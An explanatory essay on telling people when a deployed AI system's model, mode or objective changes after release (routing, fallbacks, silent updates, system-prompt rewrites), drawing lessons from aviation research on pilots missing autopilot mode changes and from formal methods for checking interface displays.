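# Making Objective and Mode Changes Visible to People Affected by Deployed AI

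## What can change in an AI system after release, and whom it affects

An AI system in everyday use, such as a chatbot, a hospital's triage tool or the software that drives a car, can start to behave differently while its name and screen stay the same. Disclosure means telling the people affected that the system has changed and how. Changes can come from the company that develops the model (the provider), from the business or agency that puts the system in front of people and sets its instructions (the operator, or "deployer" in EU law), or from automatic rules and faults. Only some changes come with a notice on the screen or an entry in a public log.

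Take an ordinary conversation. On Monday a woman with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her tablets. The answer is long: it names the interaction, asks about her kidneys and suggests an alternative. On Thursday she opens the same chat, types the same question and gets two sentences telling her to ask a pharmacist. She remembers changing nothing. Depending on the product, any of these could lie behind it:

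- She has used up an allowance. In mid-2026 ChatGPT's Plus and Go subscribers could send up to 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats moved to a smaller "mini" model until the limit reset, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.
- The provider has retired the model. OpenAI warned that older chats ran on newer equivalents and that their outputs might differ.
- She asked for shorter answers in some other chat. In ChatGPT such settings applied at once to every conversation, including ongoing ones.
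- A classifier, meaning a separate automated check that labels a request or an answer, has flagged something. On Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, these checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. A leaflet she uploaded could set one off.
- The business running the chatbot has rewritten its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before her message and that she normally does not see.
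- A web search has turned up different pages.
- Something has broken.
- Nothing has changed. Language models pick their words partly by chance, and two runs of the same model can differ.

These all look the same to her, but they call for different responses. If she has run out of messages, she can wait. If the leaflet triggered the check, she can remove it. If the business has told its chatbot not to discuss medicines, she needs another source. Without knowing which happened, she may well assume Thursday's two sentences are the considered answer of the system she used on Monday. A mode is a state in which the same input gets a different kind of response than it would in another state. Cockpit researchers call it a mode error when someone acts correctly for the mode they believe is active but wrongly for the one that is.

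### The parts and layers of a deployed system

People say "the model" when they mean the whole product, which hides most of the places where a change can happen. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that definitions often don't clearly separate models from systems. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. The European Commission also counts the interface as a component of the system under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

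The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Without changing the weights, engineers can change any step in how a typical chatbot handles a message. First, the interface takes in the typed message, and a router chooses which of several models will answer. The software puts the system prompt in front of the message, and a retrieval component may add passages from documents, web pages or earlier conversations. The model then produces an answer, perhaps using tools such as a calculator or a booking system. Classifiers check the input, the output, or both. Finally, the interface shows the result, sometimes with a label naming the model.

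Such changes can matter as much as a new model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the behaviour.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers. At the model layer, the weights change through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes them cheaper to run). The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing, the amount of computation a model may use for an answer, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model reads. The surface layer includes differences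 between a provider's chatbot and its API (the channel through which other companies' software calls the model), as well as mid-session swaps of one model for another. The layers overlap somewhat, since a mid-session swap is also a routing decision. The distinction is useful because, as Abraham and Bucknall observe, current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, and many changes happen elsewhere.

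They call an update silent when it materially affects users' experience and isn't publicly disclosed, even if the model's weights don't change. An unannounced change to a safety classifier therefore counts, but a new model released with a version number and public documentation does not. When they score companies, they use a stricter test that requires the disclosure to tie the change to a named version and an effective date. A note saying only that answers "have improved" would fail this test.

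This definition depends on whether an update is on the public record, so it doesn't capture whether the people affected hear of it. An entry in a developers' log is enough to keep an update from counting as silent, though the woman with the ibuprofen question will never open the log. The same is true for job applicants whom a recruiter ranks with an updated system.

A model's name does not reliably show which version is running. "GPT-5", for example, names a product line rather than a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven providers that run both an API and a consumer chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using. On the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, the name deepseek-chat stayed the same while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published notes on those releases,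 but a developer who watched only the name would have missed them. Settings that reduce random variation in answers work within a snapshot and cannot guarantee that the provider will keep using it.

### Four questions to ask of any change

Engineers can use layers to locate a change. For the people the system affects, it matters more who started the change, how long it lasts, whether it alters the system's abilities or its objective, and whether anyone planned it.

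Who starts a change largely determines who still needs to be told, because whoever starts it usually knows about it. A ChatGPT user who picks a lower thinking level needs no announcement. When the administrator of a company workspace restricts which models its members may use, the members may not know. Providers start changes too. With the release of GPT-6, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model but did not move those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The system itself can also start a change by applying a rule the provider wrote earlier, with nobody deciding at that moment. For example, when a subscriber on the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium setting.

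A change can last for a single message or be permanent. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, announced tests of a router that could move sensitive or emotional messages to a model designed to take extra care with them. In the statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley said that the routing worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This gives users little protection, because a user who does not suspect a switch has no reason to ask, and the switch is over before anyone could read about it in a log. Anthropic's fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model, lasts longer, because the menu stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back.

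A system in a degraded mode keeps working, but with less capability, accuracy or scope than usual. An objective change instead alters what the system is told or trained to pursue, as when a shop instructs its assistant to recommend the house brand. The assistant may be as capable and fluent as before, so the customer is unlikely to notice the change from its answers alone.

A change in a system's ability is sometimes hard to separate from a change in its aim. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, imagine a stroke-triage tool that recommends treating a patient on the spot, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. After a scanner upgrade, the provider retrains the tool on newer cases and recalibrates its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The provider has therefore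 also shifted the balance between transferring too many patients and transferring too few, which is closer to a change of aim.

The AI Act distinguishes planned from unplanned changes to high-risk systems, those whose purpose makes them sensitive for safety or rights. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change that the provider did not foresee and that affects compliance counts as a "substantial modification" and triggers a new assessment. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment do not count. But these changes are planned only from the provider's point of view, and a fallback designed months ago can still surprise the person whose conversation it interrupts.

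Faults are worse because they can also affect the notice that should tell users about a change. In August 2026, users in the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* reported that a mini model was answering them while the label on its messages still named the stronger model they had selected. If they were right, the label was worse than no label because it misled them about which model they were using. Someone replied that a team was looking into it, and the cause remains unconfirmed.

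The four answers vary independently of one another:

| Change | Started by | Lasts | Ability or aim | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User picks a lower thinking level | User | Until the user picks again | Ability | Yes |
| Shop tells its assistant to favour the house brand | Operator | Until the next rewrite | Aim | Yes |
| OpenAI moves "Latest" selections to GPT-6 | Provider | Until the next such move | Ability, possibly aim | Yes |
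| Router sends a sensitive message to another model | System, under the provider's rule | One message | Both | The rule, not the moment |
| Claude falls back after a classifier flags a file | System, under the provider's rule | Rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back | Ability | The rule, not the moment |
| Mini model answers under another model's label (users' reports) | Unknown | Unknown | Ability | Apparently not |

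### The people a change affects

An affected person is anyone whose interests depend on how the system behaves, even if they never use it. Researchers divide this group in different ways. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) separates users from stakeholders. In its example, an AI recommends 30 mg of penicillin and the doctor, who is the user, prescribes 50 mg. The patient and the patient's caregivers are stakeholders because they are affected by the result. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes decision makers, who work with an AI, from decision subjects, who bear the consequences of that joint work. *IEEE P7001* (2021), which presents a draft standard for transparency in autonomous systems, lists users separately from the general public and bystanders but has no separate group for decision subjects.

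Together, these give four groups: users, the operator's staff, people a decision is about, and bystanders. One person can belong to two groups at once, like the doctor, who uses the system and works for the hospital that operates it.

A provider can put a notice on the user's screen, though users may miss it. When Claude falls back to another model, Anthropic shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that gave it. This works where Anthropic controls the screen. Companies that build their own products on the Claude API must configure fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns to their software with a stop reason. The customer then sees only what the company chose to display.

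A notice shown to a user may not reach the operator's staff, who may be looking at a different screen. Suppose a guest asks a hotel's chatbot about cancellation terms. The chatbot switches to a weaker model, displays a notice of the change in the guest's window, and gives a wrong answer. The next morning, the desk clerk has to deal with an angry guest but can see only the booking, not the notice.

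Ferrario and Hatherley propose a banner in the clinicians' interface that gives the date of an update and warns that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. An 80-year-old stroke patient on a stretcher cannot see the banner and could do little with it in the minutes available, so her protection depends on whether the doctor has read and understood it. Ferrario and Hatherley also imagine a case in which a registrar, unaware of an update made four days earlier, keeps a patient for monitoring who needed a transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that the registrar knew about the update.

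A pedestrian beside a driverless car that enters an emergency manoeuvre has no screen and no dealings with the company. A message to the passenger doesn't reach her, so she needs a light, a sound or a movement of the car that she can understand from the pavement.

Sending more notices to more people is not enough by itself. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) warns that dense information about a model can overload people without technical training, and that existing tools tire and mislead even those who have it. Disclosure therefore needs a test of which changes are material, meaning large enough in a given use to alter what an affected person should believe or do. Timing also matters. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), which deals with public-sector AI, favours real-time over retrospective transparency, because the longer people wait after a decision, the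 harder it is for them to engage with it and the longer any damage can continue. The person being judged probably needs information sooner than an auditor does, and in much less detail.

### Being told about an AI, about a decision, and about a change

Suppose a woman applies for a loan in March, gets an offer and lets it lapse. In April the bank updates the model that scores applicants. In May she applies again with the same income and debts, and the bank refuses.

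Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required that people be told they are dealing with an AI from the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes systems that work only in the background, so the duty does not cover the scoring model. If she had applied through a chatbot, the disclosure would have told her that it was an AI, but it would not have revealed any change between March and May.

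Another kind explains a single decision. When a decision rests on certain high-risk systems and significantly affects a person, *Article 86* of the Act entitles that person to get from the operator a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. She might learn that her debts were too high for her income, even though they were just as high in March.

Neither shows her that the bank changed the system in April, which explains the difference. Disclosure of change, the subject here, covers how a system differs from its earlier versions. Even specialists face a form of this problem, which Hatherley calls "update opacity". They cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish this from explaining single decisions, and they note that such explanations can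 also become invalid when the model changes. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with €2,000 less debt, that is true of the model that refused her. She may spend a year paying off the €2,000 and then apply to a changed model for which it is no longer true.

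## What aviation learned from mode changes that pilots missed

The loan applicant got no sign that the bank had changed its model. When an airliner's autopilot changes mode, a short code changes on the display in front of the pilots, but they often miss it. For more than thirty years, researchers have used simulators, eye-trackers and accident files to find out why, and regulators have written some of the answers into the rules for building airliners.

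### How an autopilot changes mode

The autopilot on a modern airliner has many modes. Some control climb and descent, some control turns, and others control engine thrust. A typical airliner had about 25 modes in 2004, according to a Boeing count quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). A strip called the flight mode annunciator, usually part of each pilot's main display, shows codes for the modes in use.

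The crew makes some mode changes directly. A pilot dials in a new heading, presses the heading button, and the aircraft turns. She caused the change, so she knows which code to check and when.

Other changes happen well after the action that set them up. A pilot who wants to climb to 10,000 feet dials that altitude into a panel and selects a climb mode. Near 10,000 feet, the autopilot switches by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off, then to another that holds the altitude. Crews also deliberately arm modes that engage later. Before landing, they arm the approach mode, which takes over when the aircraft meets the radio beams that lead to the runway. By then, minutes may have passed, and the pilot may be busy talking to a controller.

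The system can also change mode without any request from the crew, often to protect the aircraft. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, describes how the Boeing 737-300's system dropped the selected climb rate when it was too steep and reverted to a mode that kept a safe airspeed. If the glideslope, the beam that marks the descent path, failed below 1,500 feet, both autopilots disconnected. Above 1,500 feet, the aircraft kept descending at its current rate, and the glideslope pointer vanished from the main display.

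In December 2007 the captain of a 737-700 reported such a change to NASA's incident database, in an account that Rosenkrans quotes. The aircraft was turning to an assigned heading when it hit the wake of another plane, and the system dropped out of the heading mode. Neither pilot saw the mode code change. They found out when a controller corrected them, and by then they were about 70 degrees off course.

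Most automation surprises come from mode changes that crews armed earlier or never requested. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term "automation surprise" for a situation in which the autopilot does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. They argue that the risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew doesn't fully understand how the system works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also found that crews generally discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down. Sometimes that leaves too little time to recover.

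A pilot's own action can also trigger an unintended mode change. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which would ordinarily only have given the autopilot a new target. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target and had already begun to level off. In that phase, the same action engaged a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know the aircraft had begun to level off, expected no mode change, and so had little reason to check for one. Ten seconds before impact, the crew understood what had happened.

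### What pilots knew, and what they looked at

Sarter and Woods wanted to know how common such gaps were among working pilots. They recruited 20 from an airline, 14 with experience on the 737-300 and 6 who were about to finish training on it. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. An instructor sat in the other seat and played air traffic control, while an observer noted what the pilot did and asked questions during quiet stretches.

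On routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty. They did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. During a takeoff run, the autothrottle controls the thrust levers until 64 knots, so a pilot who stops earlier has to disconnect it, or the levers will advance again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen of the 20 left this step out of their answer. Three of them corrected themselves when the researchers asked about it directly, and two more said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. Of the four who included the step, one thought disconnecting the autothrottle was standard procedure and didn't know what it prevented.

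The pilots were answering a question rather than aborting a real takeoff, and a pilot who felt the levers moving might well have stopped them. But other results also showed gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Only five could name both of the main codes that appear during the takeoff run. A pilot might also need to get out of the approach mode after it has locked on to the beams, to avoid a collision. When the researchers asked how to do this, three pilots knew all three ways and seven knew none.

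The researchers also switched off the glideslope signal during the final descent. Some pilots took several minutes to realise something was wrong, although the pointer had disappeared from the display they were looking at. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing something from a display may be a poor way to indicate a problem.

Experience helped in some ways. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups did not differ much on most of the unusual tasks. Experienced pilots also seemed to overestimate what they knew. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant told the researchers afterwards.

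In a companion paper published in *Human Factors* in 1995, Sarter and Woods argued for a broader concept of mode error. Psychologists had developed the concept by watching people use word processors, which did nothing until someone pressed a key, so users could make a mode error only by acting. An autopilot can change mode by itself, so a pilot can also make a mode error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods used the term "mode awareness" for the skill that prevents this, the ability to follow what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

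Better displays may not solve the problem. In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans describes, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Although the display announced every change in the normal way, 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended flight path. Rosenkrans also quotes a 2004 paper in which Boeing researchers wrote that 30 to 40 percent of mode changes go undetected, even though a green box appears briefly around the new code. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of pilots or flights or define "undetected", so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

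An eye-tracking study found a similar number, though it measured where pilots looked. Sarter (2024) describes the 2006 study, by Björklund and colleagues, in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US aviation regulator. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a 737 simulator, and the autopilot changed mode a total of 418 times. Pilots looked at the new code within ten seconds in 47 percent of cases and within ten to twenty seconds in another 13 percent. In the remaining 40 percent, they never looked at it. A pilot who has just pressed a button may know about the change without looking, so the crew did not necessarily miss all of those changes.

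In the same study, pilots triggered 247 of the changes and the automation triggered the other 171. The pilots were about equally likely to check either kind, so they do not seem to neglect automatic changes in particular. The more likely explanation is that failing to check matters little when a pilot ordered the change and much more when nobody did.

Not all the studies show pilots ignoring the codes. In one experiment that Sarter reviews, pilots spent 4.7 percent of their viewing time on them, and in another 2.5 percent. But in a NASA study of ten airline crews flying approaches, the monitoring pilot glanced at them about every four seconds. Approaches involve many mode changes close together, so crews may look more when they expect more to happen.

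The study with the 2.5 percent figure, run by NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois, also tested whether pilots who look at a code take it in. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera tracked their eyes. At three points the researchers displayed a mode code that was wrong for that part of the flight. According to Sarter, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the false code each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong. In fairness to the others, the false codes did not affect how the aircraft flew, and its speed and height were correct.

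Missing a mode did have consequences during the cruise, when a change of altitude left the aircraft in a mode that would not begin the planned descent. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots selected the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the code for the wrong mode but did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

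Mumaw and Billman conclude that a display has to get a person to look at the code, register it, understand what it implies, foresee what will happen and then act. The nine pilots had looked at the code, and the display had worked as designed. A company that proves it displayed a notice on a screen has therefore shown only that its users had a chance to read it.

### Three accidents

A mode problem is seldom the only cause of an airliner crash. The three crashes below involve different problems, and a better mode display alone would not have prevented all of them.

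On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him. The crew still wanted to land, and after they engaged the autopilot, the first officer kept pushing the control column forward to hold the nose down. In go-around mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to bring the nose up. When the captain finally gave up the landing and added power, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, later described "conflicting actions taken by the flight crew and the airplane's autopilot" (quoted in Rosenkrans). The crew knew which mode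 the aircraft was in, but they did not manage to get out of it and seem not to have realised how far the autopilot had moved the stabiliser.

On the night of 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls dropped from "normal law", in which computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. A message about the change appeared, and one pilot read part of it aloud. His colleague kept holding the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It fell into the sea a few minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

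The French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then entered a hidden silent mode when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which made the action seem like a mistake.

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX without telling pilots or including it in their manual, so they did not know there was a mode to recognise. MCAS pushed the nose down in certain conditions when a pilot was flying by hand, and it relied on a single sensor. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people.

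Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser covered its failure. This argument has some support, since a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. But Boeing was relying on crews to diagnose, within seconds and amid several other alerts, the failure of a system they had never heard of. Knowing about MCAS was not enough either. By March 2019 Boeing had told airlines about it, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did switch the motor off, but they still lost control and 157 people died.

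Regulators grounded the 737 MAX around the world. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors and limit how often it could act, and pilots had to train on it. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. According to the Justice Department, the manuals did not mention MCAS because of that deception. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the department's request. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew.

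### What the rules now require

US autopilot rules went unamended from 1964 until 2006, when the FAA revised them jointly with its European counterpart. By then, Rosenkrans reports, the FAA had called crews' lack of awareness of modes and mode changes a significant safety vulnerability. The central requirement, in section 25.1329(i) of the federal aviation regulations, is that the cockpit must indicate "the current mode of operation, including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions" (FAA, 2022). A reversion is a change the system makes by itself, usually to a more basic mode.

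A circular, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), tells manufacturers how they can comply. It repeats the legal requirements with the word "must" and adds recommendations with "should". The following points bear most directly on the failures described above:

- The position of a switch cannot be the only indication of a mode, because a switch records what the crew asked for.
- Pilots should be able to see what the system is doing, what it will do next and which targets it is using. Active and armed modes should appear in different places and colours.
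- When an armed mode takes over, something should draw the eye, such as a box that flashes for about ten seconds.
- If the system departs from what the crew commanded, it should show this promptly.
- If the automatic thrust control switches itself on, the reason should be obvious to the crew.
- Taking guidance bars off a display is not enough to show that someone has switched the guidance off, because they can disappear for other reasons.
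- When a pilot pushes hard on the controls, the autopilot should disconnect. If a design does not do this, pushing against it must not create a hazard. At Nagoya it did.

The circular recommends a clear indication only for changes that are "operationally relevant". The FAA's example is the mode that levels an aircraft off at its chosen altitude. This mode is brief, but while it is active the same pilot action can have a different effect, as at Bangalore. When the autopilot goes from capturing the runway beam to tracking it, nothing changes for the pilot, so the display need not show it.

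The FAA also accepts that "mode annunciation alone may be insufficient", especially when a crew is busy. It therefore asks manufacturers to consider the consequences of the crew missing a change, and to add an alert where they are serious enough. Section 25.1322 ranks these alerts. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness but allows a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require later action. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013) notes that warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. Designers usually use a light and a sound. The same section also requires them to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, because crews who hear too many stop responding to them.

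The timing of an alert matters as much as its volume. For instance, an autopilot can quietly compensate for ice on one wing by holding the controls further and further to one side. When it reaches its limit and disconnects, the aircraft may roll suddenly, surprising a pilot who didn't know anything was wrong. The FAA therefore recommends alerting the crew early enough for them to take over before the autopilot disconnects. Engineers call this "bark before bite". Designers of partly automated cars face a similar problem when the car must return control to the driver.

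It is hard to tell how much safer these rules have made flying. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) specifies that they apply only to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so many airliners kept their older displays. According to Sarter, seven years after the revision a working group of regulators and industry again raised concerns about how well pilots monitor their automation.

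Some designers think the underlying problem is that airliners have too many modes, which better annunciation doesn't fix. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing concept with only seven modes, labelled by what the aircraft does, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". A pilot who reads "CLIMB" doesn't have to remember a rule to work out what comes next. But airlines would have had to retrain pilots who already knew the old system.

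### Which lessons hold for people who are not pilots

Unlike the woman who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen, a pilot has training on the aircraft, a colleague in the next seat and a duty to watch what the aircraft does. Ordinary users may therefore miss more mode changes than pilots do, but the cockpit studies can't establish this because the displays differ. Pilots divide their attention among dozens of indications, and the mode codes are small abbreviations on one display. A chatbot user is usually reading a single column of text, where a plain sentence announcing a change has far less to compete with.

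The rule about switches is one of the findings that depend very little on who is looking. The model menu in a chatbot works like a selector switch, because it records the user's choice. The mislabelled answers that ChatGPT users reported suggest that a label helps only if the software takes it from the model that produced the answer.

The details missing from the woman's second answer are similarly like the vanished glideslope pointer. She would notice their absence only if she remembered the first answer quite well. If trained pilots can look at a familiar display for minutes without noticing that something is missing, a provider should not expect users to infer a switch to a weaker mode from what an answer leaves out.

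Wording matters for a similar reason. Nine pilots looked at the code for the wrong mode without realizing that their aircraft would not descend. The name of a fallback model probably means even less to most chatbot users. The woman would know what to do differently if the notice read, "A less capable model wrote this answer, so check the dose with a pharmacist." The FAA's test of relevance also applies to chatbots, so a change deserves attention if the same action by the user would now have a different result. Providers can also borrow the early warning, at least where they can foresee the change. A subscriber warned that she has ten messages left could save them for her most important questions.

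Other parts of aviation's approach depend on having trained pilots. Airlines teach crews what each mode does, and many have them call out every change so that the other pilot can check it. Nobody can train hundreds of millions of chatbot users on modes, especially when providers keep changing them, so a public notice has to be understandable without training. A box that flashes for ten seconds works only if someone is watching at that moment. The notice would need to stay attached to the chatbot's answer, because a person may come back to the answer weeks later or forward it to a relative.

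Pilots who miss the code may still notice from the altimeter or the view from the window that the aircraft isn't doing what they expected. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover mode changes this way. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question often has no independent way to check the answer. She asked because she didn't know, and a poor answer can be as fluent as a good one. A missed notice could therefore mislead her for much longer than a missed code misleads a crew, so in this respect the case for a clear notice is stronger outside the cockpit.

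An alert is useful to pilots because they can disconnect the autopilot and fly the aircraft themselves. The stroke patient and the loan applicant can't take over from the AI, so an alert has to go to someone who can.

That makes the hospital registrar the closest match to a pilot. Registrars are trained professionals on duty who can overrule the tool. The evidence on missed codes should worry any hospital that plans to rely on a banner. But the comparison with an autopilot that changes mode in flight doesn't quite fit, because the provider changed the triage tool four days before the registrar used it. The 737 MAX is a closer parallel. Lion Air's crew needed to know about MCAS before they took off, just as the registrar needed to hear about the update before the shift began, while there was still time to ask what it would change.

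## Deciding which changes people need to be told about

The registrar in the stroke unit needed to hear about one update before the shift began. In the same months the provider may have shipped dozens more, such as security patches, new software libraries and a redesigned menu. If the hospital had passed on every one, the registrar might well have stopped reading before the one about elderly patients arrived. Because it passed on none, the registrar relied on knowledge of a version that had been replaced. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject stopping updates altogether. Scanners and patients keep changing, and a frozen tool gradually stops fitting them.

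Someone therefore has to choose which changes to tell people about, and researchers have proposed several tests. One compares what a system will do with what its user expects. Another measures how much the system has changed since its release, and a third looks for changes in particular capabilities, behaviours and parts. These tests can give different answers about the same change.

### Comparing the machine with what its user believes

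One rainy night the researcher Asaf Degani was driving in slow traffic and set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. Nothing in the car showed that it was engaged. He left the highway and took his foot off the pedal to slow for a curve. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt. He lost control of the car as it entered an intersection, which was empty.

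Degani knew how cruise control works, but that could not have helped him predict what the car would do when he lifted his foot off the pedal. Andre and Degani (1997) point out in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* that the switches were in the same position whether the driver had never set a speed or had set one and was overriding it with the pedal. The car would keep slowing if he had never set a speed, but would eventually pull forward if he had. He had to remember which to expect, and they argue that a display should make that unnecessary.

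Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann turned this idea into a procedure that software can carry out. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, they start with a diagram of the machine's states and the events that move it from one state to another. A second diagram represents what the user knows from the display and the manual. The designer then sorts the machine's states into classes according to the user's task. The user must always be able to tell which class the machine is in and which it will enter next, but can ignore differences within a class.

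The software runs the machine's diagram and the user's diagram side by side. Every event updates the machine's diagram, but it updates the user's diagram only if the display shows the event. Each step produces a pair made up of the machine's actual state and the state the user believes it is in. If the two states belong to different classes, the pair is an error state. If the display shows an event that the user's diagram doesn't include, the pair is a blocking state. A display is correct for the task when the software has checked every reachable pair and found no error or blocking states.

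The woman with the ibuprofen question might have an assistant with two modes. In normal mode, it checks her question against the list of tablets she has uploaded. In fallback mode, a weaker model gives general advice and ignores the list. She needs to know whether an answer has taken her tablets into account, so each mode belongs in its own class. The fallback starts when a classifier flags something in her file, and it later ends automatically.

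| Event | Actual mode | Her belief, no notice | Her belief, notice when fallback starts | Her belief, notice at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation opens | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Classifier flags her file | Fallback | Normal (error) | Fallback | Fallback |
| Fallback ends | Normal | Normal | Fallback (error) | Normal |

Without a notice, she assumes that general advice takes her blood-pressure tablets into account. A notice only at the start prevents this, but she later makes the milder error of dismissing an answer that did take them into account. She needs notices at both the start and the end to keep her belief correct throughout. The wording can also fail if a notice gives only the name of a model she has never heard of. The display then shows an event that her picture of the assistant doesn't include, which is a blocking state.

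The classification depends on the task. A man who uses the same assistant to write a birthday poem may not care which model answers, so for him both modes belong to one class. Heymann and Degani also require, before a designer may treat two states as one, that any sequence of later events, including the user's actions, lead to the same classes from either state. If the man next wants to upload a photograph and the fallback model cannot read images, he needs the notice, preferably before he looks for the photograph.

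The main example, a gearbox, shows how easily intuition about displays goes wrong. The gearbox has three speeds (low, medium and high) and eight internal states divided among them. Pushing the lever up leads to medium from two of the three low states, but straight to high from the third. A display that shows only the speed therefore can't tell the driver what the lever will do. A second display, which splits low in two, looks like a sensible fix but also fails, because after one automatic shift it leads the driver to expect high when the gearbox goes to medium. According to the procedure, the driver has to be able to tell all three low states apart, but the display can safely merge the two medium states into one and the three high states into another, leaving five states to follow instead of eight.

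Heymann and Degani's rules also allow a display to leave out an event that never changes anything in the simplified diagram, and to announce interchangeable events with one message. So a chatbot could use one notice for every cause of a fallback, but only if the user would do the same thing in each case. The woman would respond differently to a used-up allowance than to a flagged file.

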